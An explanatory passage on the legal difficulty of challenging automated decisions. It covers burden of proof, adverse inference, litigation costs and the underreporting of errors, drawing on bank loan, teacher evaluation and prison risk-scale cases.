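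An article on Mondaq about Nigerian law describes how hard it is for a bank customer to challenge an app's decision to reject her loan application in under 30 seconds. She would normally have to prove the decision was wrong, but she doesn't know what data the bank used, how it weighted them, or whether the training data represented people in her situation. The article argues that judges should adapt existing rules, such as the one that lets a court presume that evidence a party withholds would have counted against that party (an "adverse inference").

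A court in New Mexico went further and put the burden of proof on the state. According to the National Education Policy Center, it suspended all consequences of teachers' value-added scores until someone could show that the system was reliable, valid and fair. The trial was repeatedly postponed, but the scores had no consequences for teachers in the meantime. In Ewert's case, by contrast, the prison service could go on using its scales for most of the 18 years between his first grievance and the final judgment.

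The objection to shifting the burden is that a useful tool may go unused until someone finishes a study, and that its replacement may be worse. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that questions about treatment and supervision have often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice, which nobody has validated either. A court could meet this objection by setting a deadline for the study, or by letting the institution keep using the tool only for groups it has tested the tool on.

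### What it costs, and who never sues

People who challenge automated decisions need experts with access to material they can examine. Jain submitted two statements in Bridges's case, but without the training data he couldn't say whether the software was biased. The Houston expert examined computer code and still couldn't reproduce a score.

The Houston lawsuit began in 2014 and took three years. In the settlement, the district agreed to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, American School & University, 2017). That comes to about $39 for each of the union's 6,100 or so members. A teacher suing alone would have had to find several years' pay without knowing whether she would get any of it back.

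Most people who receive a bad decision have no union to help them challenge it, and some don't know that a model was involved. The article on Mondaq cites a 2021 study of 22 Nigerian commercial banks, only four of which disclosed in their privacy notices that they made automated decisions. Emily Hill and Jessica Wolfe, lawyers at Aboriginal Legal Services, which intervened in Ewert's case, say the Canadian prison system is so opaque that only cases like his give outsiders a glimpse of how it makes such decisions. The system had used the scales on many other Indigenous prisoners.

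Court records are therefore a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong. They are probably even less reliable for errors that occur because a group is rare in the training data. Such a group is often rare in the population too, so its members are less likely to meet, notice a pattern and share the cost of a lawsuit. They also have fewer decisions to present as evidence.

Even in Houston, where a union was looking for cases, many disputes never reached a hearing. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post without termination proceedings, so nobody tested whether their scores were right.
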